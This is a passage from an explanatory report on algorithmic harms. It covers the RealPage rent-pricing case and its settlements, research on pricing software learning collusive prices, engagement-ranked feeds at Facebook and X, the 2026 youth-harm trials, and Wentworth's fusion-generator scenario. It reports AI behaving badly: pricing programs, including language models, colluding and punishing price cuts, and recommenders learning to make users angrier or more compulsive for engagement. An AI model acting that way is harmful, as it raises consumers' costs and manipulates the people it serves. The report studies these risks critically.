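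Shared software can remove most of the temptation to undercut. If it receives both landlords' lease data every day, it will detect a cut almost at once and recommend a lower rent to the other landlord. The landlord who cut gains 3.1 while the rival still charges 5, then loses 2.8 in every later period if both go back to 3.33. The gain is gone by the second of those periods, and the faster the software responds, the smaller it is to begin with. A floor also helps keep rents up. If the program never recommends less than 4.5, a landlord who wants to charge 3.75 has to override it.

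In the simplest version, the program maximises the landlords' combined profit and recommends 5 to both. The government claimed that the shared data and the guardrails pushed rents in the same direction, and it did not need to show that RealPage's software had such a target.

### The case and the defence

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the government had to identify an agreement. It alleged that the landlords had agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage for use in one another's pricing, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use software that aligned its pricing with its competitors'. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software,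 arguing that another vendor could hardly compete without collecting the same private data.

The complaint also alleges that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices, and used the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships" to explain its effect. It says competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage held for its customers. If a jury believed this, it would be hard to argue that the landlords had merely bought the same pricing tool.

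RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues that the private data made rents lower, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent and a program using only advertised rents would overestimate the market. The company also says that landlords make their own decisions and that its software reduces vacancies.

Weissman's argument is reasonable, since more accurate data can lead a program to cut a rent that is too high. But the argument doesn't explain why the program needed a firm floor and a flexible ceiling, which would bias even accurate recommendations upwards.

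ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord told RealPage it had begun raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Nobody can tell how much of that increase came from the software without knowing how rents changed in similar buildings nearby.

### Estimates of the effect on rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, University of Pennsylvania economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim worked out which property managers had adopted pricing software and matched this to data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times than others in the same market. This supports part of RealPage's defence, since a program that cuts rents in a slump is responding to demand. But rents were higher where more landlords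 had adopted the software, even in buildings that did not use it.

Higher rents in those places might have had other causes, such as a growing local economy that attracted both tenants and software salesmen. Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated tenants' demand and tested whether rents were closer to what landlords would charge if they maximised only their own profits or if they took account of one another's. In the two-landlord example, this means testing whether the observed rent is closer to 3.33 or 5. The data fitted coordination better, and they estimated that it added about $25 a month to the average rent in buildings using the software.

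The test is only as reliable as the estimate of demand. If a landlord in the example lost 1.5 tenants instead of 2 for each rent increase of 1, landlords setting rents separately would also charge 5, and an economist who assumed a loss of 2 would wrongly conclude that they had formed a cartel.

In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. Building on Calder-Wang and Kim's approach, the council modelled how much rents rise when landlords who share a program price jointly. It put the cost at an average of $70 a month for each apartment priced with such software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The council thought the total was probably too low, partly because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors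 do.

The council's figure uses the same method as the earlier one, so it is not independent confirmation. It estimates the cost of coordination assuming that it happened as modelled, which RealPage disputes, and it came from an administration that was suing the company. An effect of tens of dollars a month seems plausible, but the evidence that the software raised rents is better than the evidence on how much.

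### What the settlements changed

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. The company admitted nothing and paid no penalty to the federal government. Its main obligations are these:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may generally use only public data and the building owner's own private data.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force.
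- Any limit on price changes must allow decreases as large as increases, and each landlord must set the limit for itself.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one, and each landlord must choose its own settings for auto-accept.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The judgment allows narrow exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, the software may use another owner's data from a different metropolitan area. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

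A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement binds only the federal government and RealPage. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, that the state's own case was continuing. The state alleges in that case that landlords used the software for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, RealPage has since argued that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states dispute this.

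MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that the same court entered a judgment between nine states and LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, in June 2026. LivCor agreed to pay $7 million and denied any wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) is stricter than the RealPage settlement in one respect, because LivCor's own pricing software may not use other companies' private data, however old. But it lets LivCor use any product that complies with RealPage's judgment, so LivCor could still get recommendations from a model trained on its competitors' old leases.

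Most of the other landlords have settled. Multifamily Dive reported in September that Pinnacle was the latest to settle with the Justice Department, which left Camden Property Trust as the only one of the six that had not. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly that amount in the renters' own lawsuit against RealPage and many landlords. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial. The software has changed and renters will get some money, but none of these settlements decides whether what RealPage did was illegal.

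### Programs that learn high prices separately

The landlords who used RealPage shared a program and their data. Economists have also asked whether separate programs could reach high prices with no shared data and no instruction to cooperate. The idea dates from around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), but it became prominent with an experiment by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

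They put two simulated sellers in a market and had a simple learning program, called Q-learning, set each one's price. Each program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, p) for every situation s, here the prices that both sellers charged last time, and every price p it might charge next. The entry estimates the long-run profit from charging p in that situation. After each round, the program updates the entry it used:

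Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, α is how quickly it learns and δ is the weight it gives future profit. The last term is the highest entry for the new situation s′. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random. It is given no information about how demand works, or even whether it has a competitor.

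Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Their programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. In the two-landlord example, 0.85 would mean a profit of about 24.6 for each landlord. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next several rounds. The first program's cut was unprofitable. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

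Real markets differ from this one in important ways. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, averaging about 850,000 in one typical set of runs. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years to go through that many rounds, though one that changed them every minute would need less than two. A company could also train its program in a simulation first. The effect shrank with more sellers, from 0.85 with two to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

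A more basic criticism is that high prices need not involve collusion, because some programs may just be bad at competing. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler software can reach high prices without learning any threats. This software repeatedly estimates demand from past sales and chooses the best price according to that estimate. It can set prices too high if the estimate leaves out something important, such as the competitor's price.

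The two landlords can illustrate one way this could happen. Suppose each uses a separate program that looks only at its own landlord's rents and lettings, and both programs happen to raise and lower rents at the same times. Whenever the first landlord raises its rent by 1, so does the second, and the first loses one tenant instead of two. Its program therefore underestimates how much higher rents put tenants off. It estimates demand as 10 − p and recommends 5, the cartel price. If the rival's rent moves only half as much, both programs settle at 4. In both cases, the programs reach these rents without making threats or using any data about the rival. The paper's result does not require the programs to be exactly synchronised.

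*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize* and Calvano's experiment therefore describe different faults, even though the customer sees the same price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, covers both, attributing high prices either to learned retaliation or to "statistical mistakes". It also describes families of learning programs that provably reach competitive prices, so prices do not inevitably drift upwards when software sets them.

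Recent experiments have moved from these narrow learners to general-purpose language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that models acting as sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did (summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026). They could not see who had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its customers.

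*Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), in which one seller's faster pricing technology raises prices for everyone. Suppose the first of the two landlords sets its rent and the second always responds with its own best rent. The first knows that if it cuts its rent, the second will too. It therefore charges 3.57, the second charges 3.39, and both earn slightly more than under ordinary competition. This requires no collusion or error, and only one of them needs the faster software.

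### Misuse by a group or a structural harm

If the government's allegations are true, the RealPage case is close to misuse. In the health-care cases, the harm was arguably a side effect of saving money. Here the higher rent that benefits the landlord is also the harm to the tenant, so a landlord who joined in order to charge more than competition would allow intended the harm. A landlord who wanted accurate prices and never asked where the data came from was perhaps negligent, or reckless if there were warnings. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse again excludes the case, because the landlords used the product as its developer designed it.

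The harm was not structural in the strict sense, because RealPage could have prevented it by acting differently. RealPage chose what data to use and how the floor worked, and it has now changed both. A competitor might have offered the same service if RealPage had refused, but the government's monopoly claim suggests that few companies had the data. Each landlord did have a reason to join, and in a city with dozens of landlords on the software, probably no single landlord could have done much by leaving.

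Independent learners look more structural, since no one designed them to cooperate. But if petrol stations' margins rise only when both competitors adopt the software, either could prevent the increase by not using it, so the harm fails the same test. Neither owner has a reason to do this, since they may not know why their margins have improved and are unlikely to complain. The structural label fits better in a market with many sellers, where one seller giving up the software would change little, but Calvano's results suggest that separate programs also have less effect there.

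Antitrust law asks mainly whether the sellers agreed.

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement? | Who could lower prices alone? | Position in US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords give private data to one program that advises them all | Yes, with the vendor; the landlords deny one with each other | The vendor | The government considers it illegal, but the main cases ended in settlements |
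| Competitors license the same program and share no private data | Yes, with the vendor | The vendor, if the program raises prices | Harder to challenge |
| Separate programs learn to punish price cuts | No | Either seller, if there are only two | Generally legal |
| Separate programs misjudge demand | No | Either seller, if there are only two | Generally legal |

The first row remains in dispute despite the settlements. In a separate suit brought by New Jersey, RealPage and several landlords argue that the state has not plausibly alleged any agreement among the landlords, according to Octus. The second row reflects *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential information. For the last two rows, the survey of no-regret algorithms notes that competitors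 may legally arrive at the same high prices by tacit collusion, which involves no explicit agreement.

An owner's knowledge therefore matters more for blame than for this part of the law. A station owner who leaves its program running after learning that it punishes a rival's discounts has moved well up the legal scale from accident towards intent, but still hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

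Some legislators want rules that do not depend on proving a traditional agreement. New York has prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates among owners. RealPage is challenging that law in federal court, and in January the state asked the judge to dismiss the challenge (Perlman, 2026, *State Looks To Nix RealPage Case Over NY Rental Pricing Law*). Because it covers recklessness, the law would apply to a landlord who suspects the software coordinates rents and doesn't check, but probably not to two landlords who use separate programs.

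Cutting off data, as the RealPage settlement does, wouldn't stop separate programs either. It might occasionally make things worse, because a program without access to a competitor's price is more likely to misestimate demand in the way described above. RealPage's software can still use advertised rents, which should reduce this danger. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) likewise concludes that regulators should not ban every exchange of information between learning programs.

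A regulator could instead audit the prices themselves, an approach the survey takes from Hartline and colleagues (2024). The audit would measure a seller's regret, which is roughly how much more it would have earned by pricing differently while its competitors' prices stayed the same. At the competitive rent of 3.33, the two landlords have no regret. At 5, each has a regret of 3.1, since it could have earned 28.1 instead of 25. At 4, where the mistaken programs settled, the regret is 0.5. Such an audit could catch both retaliation and bad statistics without evidence of what the owner knew or intended. It would also catch a seller whose program was simply bad at setting prices, and the regulator would have to decide whether that seller should be fined or only needs better software.

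## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A social media feed ranks posts by how likely each person is to like, comment or share, so users' own reactions shape the score. Tenants have less direct influence on a rent-setting program, which scores prices by the landlord's income, because they affect that score mainly by moving in or out. Social media companies did not set out to make people angry, but Facebook was slow to change its ranking after its own researchers found that it rewarded anger, so the harm is hard to call either an accident or misuse. A feed may also gradually change the people whose reactions it predicts, which makes it less clear that the ranking program is only a tool.

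### How a feed is ranked

A platform has far more posts than anyone could read. For each candidate post, a trained model predicts the probability P that a particular user will take each of several actions. The company gives each action a weight w, and the program sorts the posts by the weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + …

X, formerly Twitter, describes its "For You" feed in its published code as ranked by predicted engagement. As an invented example, suppose a like is worth 1 point and the program has two posts to rank.

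| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| An attack on a politician | 5% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The photo ranks above the attack when a comment is worth 5 points and below it when a comment is worth 30, with the order reversing at 7.5. The predictions are the same in each case, so improving the model's accuracy would not determine which post belongs on top. That depends on the weights, which the company chooses and can change quickly.

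Companies have chosen very different weights. In documentation that accompanied Twitter's code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Business Insider has since read X's newer code, and Social Media Today reports that a reply is now worth around 5 points and copying a post's link around 20, or 40 times as much as a like. If both readings are right, the value of a reply has fallen from 54 likes to about 10.

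### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company feared that they would eventually leave. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that the company also had a less public motive, which was to reverse the decline in engagement.

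The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article by Metz, describes how staff settled on the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used past experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. A like ended up worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. The company then multiplied the total by a factor for how close the two people were: 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points.

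A comment could count as significant just by being long enough. An insult and a message of condolence could earn 30 points each, and at first the "angry" emoji earned as many points as the "love" emoji. The survey apparently didn't ask people about the content of posts or comments. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that Facebook was trying to measure something "really hard to reduce to a metric".

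The first warnings came within a year. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive articles were spreading furthest. That November a Facebook researcher found that negative comments on links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites led to more clicks. In April 2019 an internal report described complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook that they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works".

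Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and political parties have a reason to blame someone else for their own nastiness. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. But Facebook's own data scientists, who had much better data than the parties did, also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry posts more reach.

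Facebook altered the ranking quickly when it hurt usage. In April 2018 the company noticed that MSI was reducing its number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had put more video into feeds in 11 countries. Changes meant to reduce harm took longer. One part of the formula promoted posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Early tests found that weakening this part reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook did so for civic and health topics. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but she reported that the company "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

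Facebook eventually reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction, first to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. According to Metz, staff had been choosing between 0 and 0.5 and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. Facebook told CNN that it had tested MSI three times before launch and continually refined it afterwards.

### Evidence of harm

The Facebook documents record what the company believed, but they don't show how a ranking affects an ordinary user, because many other things influence how people feel about politics. Outside researchers have tried to isolate the ranking's effect.

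*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested which tweets Twitter's ranking selected. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of each user's choice of whom to follow.

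The ranked tweets expressed considerably more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side, by 0.17. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06, but valued the political ones less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Time spent is therefore a poor proxy for what people say they want, at least for politics.

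The audit recorded reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the feelings last. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) reports a field experiment on X that came closer to measuring lasting effects. The researchers recruited American users in the summer before the presidential election, and 1,256 completed the study. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of normal use, a browser extension rearranged feeds for a week so that some participants saw far fewer flagged posts and others saw more. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

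Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as the change in American opinion over three years. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had gone by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of the site, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

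The effects are small and imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it might be close to zero. The experiment tested the effect of hostile posts, not of X's ranking, and posts flagged as hostile got no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts overall did get more engagement than other posts, so Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking by engagement probably promotes political posts, including hostile ones.

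In larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for up to three months and found no significant change in polarization. This is a serious objection to the view that rankings divide people. The results may differ because switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

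Another explanation is that all these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else continued to post as before. If the main effect of ranking is that parties and publishers write nastier posts, a user with a chronological feed sees those posts too. The experiment would then show no difference between the two groups even if ranking had made both feeds worse. The Polish and Spanish complaints describe this kind of effect, but it is hard to measure without changing the ranking for a whole country.

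There is reasonably good evidence that engagement ranking favours angry and hostile posts, and suggestive evidence that such posts make people a little more hostile. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this evidence and attributes the gap between X's feed and its users' values to tensions within engagement. 404 Media (2026) reports that the study also found more "ragebait" in the feeds of people who call themselves Democrats, for reasons that are unclear.

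### The 2026 trials over harm to young users

The court cases concern a different harm, the effect of social media on children's mental health and safety. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had wilfully broken the state's consumer-protection law by hiding what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. The jury awarded $375 million in penalties (Fortune, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

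A judge has refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles award (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta and YouTube have both appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). Neither verdict isolates the effect of ranking, because the first was about concealment and the second concerned whole platforms, which also use notifications, like counts and other features to hold children's attention.

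Several other cases ended before a jury decided them. A rural Kentucky school district, whose suit was a test case for about 1,200 others, settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in May (Fortune, 2026). In August four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children and misled the public about the risks. Meta settled within two weeks. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report that the deal covers 52 attorneys general and that Meta denied the allegations.

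Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts (PPC Land, 2026). OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) adds that young users will be able to choose a non-personalised feed, and that an independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information. The feed option bears most directly on ranking, but anyone who doesn't choose it will keep the engagement-ranked feed.

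A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled with the plaintiff on 30 October (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last defendant, settled three days later (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The privacy group EPIC noted in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the states' deal does not affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. Most of these plaintiffs' claims about what the platforms did to them are still allegations.

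### Accident, misuse or competition for attention

Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted angrier users, so its ranking is not plain misuse. It might still count as misuse after the warnings under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad definition, which can include callousness. A regulator that saw the ranking as misuse would look for culprits. It might fine a company for hiding what it knew, as happened in New Mexico, or pursue accounts that deliberately provoke people. Pursuing accounts would have achieved little in Spain, where every party was doing the same thing.

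"Accident" describes the January 2018 launch fairly well, because Facebook had research behind the change and expected it to make people better off. By the end of 2019 the harm was a foreseen side effect, and on the legal scale used above for the health-care predictors, keeping the formula for the sake of engagement looks at least reckless. Regulators who think in terms of accidents would require tests before launch and audits afterwards. Facebook did test MSI before launch, but a short test on some users could hardly have revealed how political parties would behave a year later, and MSI would have passed a test that measured only engagement. An auditor would need to measure harm separately and keep measuring it.

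The structural label is harder to apply here because there are two competitions. In one, parties and publishers compete for space in the feed, and any that stays polite loses readers to the others. Spanish parties described themselves as trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. For the parties, the harm meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, since no single party could have stopped it. But Facebook had set the rules of that competition and could change them for every party at once by adjusting a ranking weight.

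The platforms themselves compete for users' attention, but how far this excuses any one of them depends on the harm. Reducing hostile posts may cost a platform very little, since Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Facebook also reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero without waiting for its rivals. The experiment lasted only a week and could have missed a small loss, and for a company with $86 billion in annual revenue, a 1% loss is $860 million. But a company that could afford the change was still free to make it, so this harm isn't structural in the strict sense.

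Excessive use by teenagers is a better candidate for structural risk. If Instagram locks a 15-year-old out after two hours, the 15-year-old can open TikTok. Instagram then loses a user who gets little extra sleep. Meta's settlement reflects this problem. News From The States reports that Meta will restrict teenagers' daily time further only if TikTok and YouTube agree to comparable measures. The extra $5 billion depends on a similar condition. Meta may prefer to pay more and have its rivals under the same limits, and it may also expect them to refuse. No company can impose limits on its rivals, so a regulator who took the structural view would impose the same limits on every platform by law.

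These remedies can be combined, as in the Meta settlement, which includes a payment, an auditor and a conditional limit. Calling the risk structural is dangerous because a company can use that label to put off changes it could make alone.

### When a feed changes its users

A feed ranker can affect the people whose behaviour it predicts, and so affect its own score. David Krueger and colleagues studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). A distributional shift is a change in the data a model receives after training. It is auto-induced when the model's own predictions or behaviour cause it.

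A program judged by how accurately it predicts clicks could improve by learning more about users or by showing them posts that make them more predictable. The second method is usually unavailable during training, because the program learns from past clicks, which it can't change. "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive "hidden" when a learning program behaves as if the incentive weren't there. It warns that a change in the training method can reveal the incentive, such as adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learning program according to its results over time.

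A company could build an outer process of this kind without noticing. Suppose it runs five versions of its feed for three months each and keeps the one with the most engagement. Each version optimizes only for the next click. But if one of them happens to make users more compulsive, it will tend to get the most engagement, and the engineers will build the next five versions from it. The process therefore favors versions that make users more compulsive, even though nobody asked for that and no version was trained to do it.

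*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) compares "myopic" recommenders, which optimise only for the user's next reaction, with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise engagement over a long period.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones, but a week of angry posts would permanently raise the second figure to 70%. A myopic ranker always shows calm posts and gets 0.5 clicks per post. Over ten weeks, a ranker that shows only angry posts gets 0.4 in the first week and 0.7 in each of the other nine, an average of 0.67. Training on ten-week totals will therefore favour the ranker that changes the user. This training needs only a record of which sequences of posts led to more clicks, so it can produce this result without an instruction to cause anger or any concept of anger in the ranker.

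Myopic rankers are not safe either. If the user had started by clicking on 51% of angry posts, the myopic ranker would have shown angry posts and changed the user too. That change would have been a side effect of choosing the next post, whereas the long-run ranker shows angry posts because they change the user.

Carroll and colleagues' remedy has three steps. Before releasing a recommender, the developer trains a model of how users' preferences change and uses it to estimate how the recommender would change them. The developer then defines "safe" changes, for example by comparison with users' original preferences or those they would develop if shown random posts. Finally, training subtracts a penalty for moving users away from the safe range. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would bring the angry plan down to 0.47 and make calm posts the better choice again. In the paper's simulations, the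 penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe preferences, whether they were myopic or trained for long-term engagement.

The users were simulated too, so the results don't show that any real platform's ranker has learned to change people for profit. Choosing the baseline is a bigger difficulty. People's tastes change for good reasons, and penalizing departures from a teenager's original preferences might keep a music app from ever introducing them to jazz. The paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences, so somebody has to decide which changes count as harmful, and platforms have an interest in that decision.

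Later work has mostly tried to replace engagement as the ranking target. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in their audit by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking.

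Asking people what they want is better than counting their clicks, but a feed that changes what people click on may also change what they say they want. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them, so over time the ranking also affects the chronological feeds that researchers compare it with.

Some researchers would instead train the ranker on whether users return to the platform later, on the theory that people come back to things they value on reflection. This seems a sensible way to reduce clickbait, but it may also introduce an incentive to change users, because training over a long horizon rewards the ranker for influencing their later behavior. A person may return, for example, because of a habit that the feed created.

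It is doubtful whether a ranker trained on long-run engagement still counts as non-agentic. A myopic ranker fits the definition reasonably well. It returns an order of posts, and the app displays them without human review, so the "execute" step that separates Karnofsky's agents from his tools happens outside the ranker. The long-run ranker also only returns an order of posts, but training has shaped that order according to its effects on people weeks later, which is close to having an aim about the world. However, it has no knowledge of harm, can only arrange posts, and would not resist if the company changed its weights. Testing how a ranker responds when its surroundings change might settle whether it is agentic, but inspecting the sorting code will not, since the code can be identical in both rankers. An auditor would have to see how long a period the training rewarded and which versions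 of the feed the company kept.

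## A working design whose danger nobody asked about

Facebook had researchers who noticed what its ranking rewarded, but a tool can also lead to harm when nobody involved suspects a problem. In 2020 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks GPT-N, an imaginary successor to OpenAI's GPT language models, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage.

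The design works as promised. The user shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the user never asked whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to raise the subject. Eventually people work this out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

GPT-N answers questions about anything, so it is not a narrow optimizer, but in the story it has no aims and only returns text. A program that only searched for generator designs, scoring each on cost, power and ease of construction, could cause the same disaster. This program would be worse in one respect, because the user couldn't have asked it about bombs.

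### The argument in steps

Wentworth uses the story to attack the idea that an AI tool is safe because it leaves all the acting to people. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A tool answers the question it gets, so its safety depends on the user asking the right questions and handling the answers well.
2. A powerful tool is most valuable for problems that are too complicated for people.
3. People are least likely to see the dangers in exactly those problems, so the user often won't know what to ask.
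4. Some mistakes are permanent, because nobody can take back a design once it is public.
5. A powerful tool is therefore unsafe by default, unless its designers build in a check that doesn't rely on the user.

The safety of a table saw also depends on its user, but the ways to lose a finger are fairly obvious. Wentworth compares a person with a powerful AI tool to a two-year-old playing on top of the saw.

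The third step is the weakest, because a danger can be easy to suspect even when the problem is very hard to solve. "Could this be a weapon?" is a natural question about a fusion device, and a user could ask "What is the worst that people could do with this?" about every design without understanding the physics. But nearly every useful design could conceivably be abused, so an honest answer might be a long list. The step therefore holds only in a weaker form: users can ask about danger, but they may be unable to judge which items are serious in a field they don't understand.

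One commenter doubted the example because a bomb-maker would also need materials and secrecy, and charging the equipment to start a fusion reaction would use enough electricity to attract an investigation. The commenter thought a gene-edited pathogen was a more likely route to mass destruction. Sceptics make a similar point about drug-design tools. The commenter's objection weakens the example more than the argument, which requires only that some design have a hidden danger.

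### Whose fault the bombs would be

GPT-N did what its user asked, so this was not an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. It also isn't a clear case of what Google DeepMind calls a mistake, because a mistake causes harm directly, and here the harm depends on strangers who may act years later. The user may have been negligent, depending on what a reasonable person would check before publishing plans for a nuclear device.

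The request wasn't misuse, since the user meant no harm. The people who later build bombs do mean harm, but they may never touch GPT-N. They misuse plans they found online, which isn't misuse of AI by Anderljung and Hazell's definition. They also couldn't have built the bombs without the user, who gave them a design to convert. Blaming them is correct but doesn't help much, because the plans have already spread widely by then.

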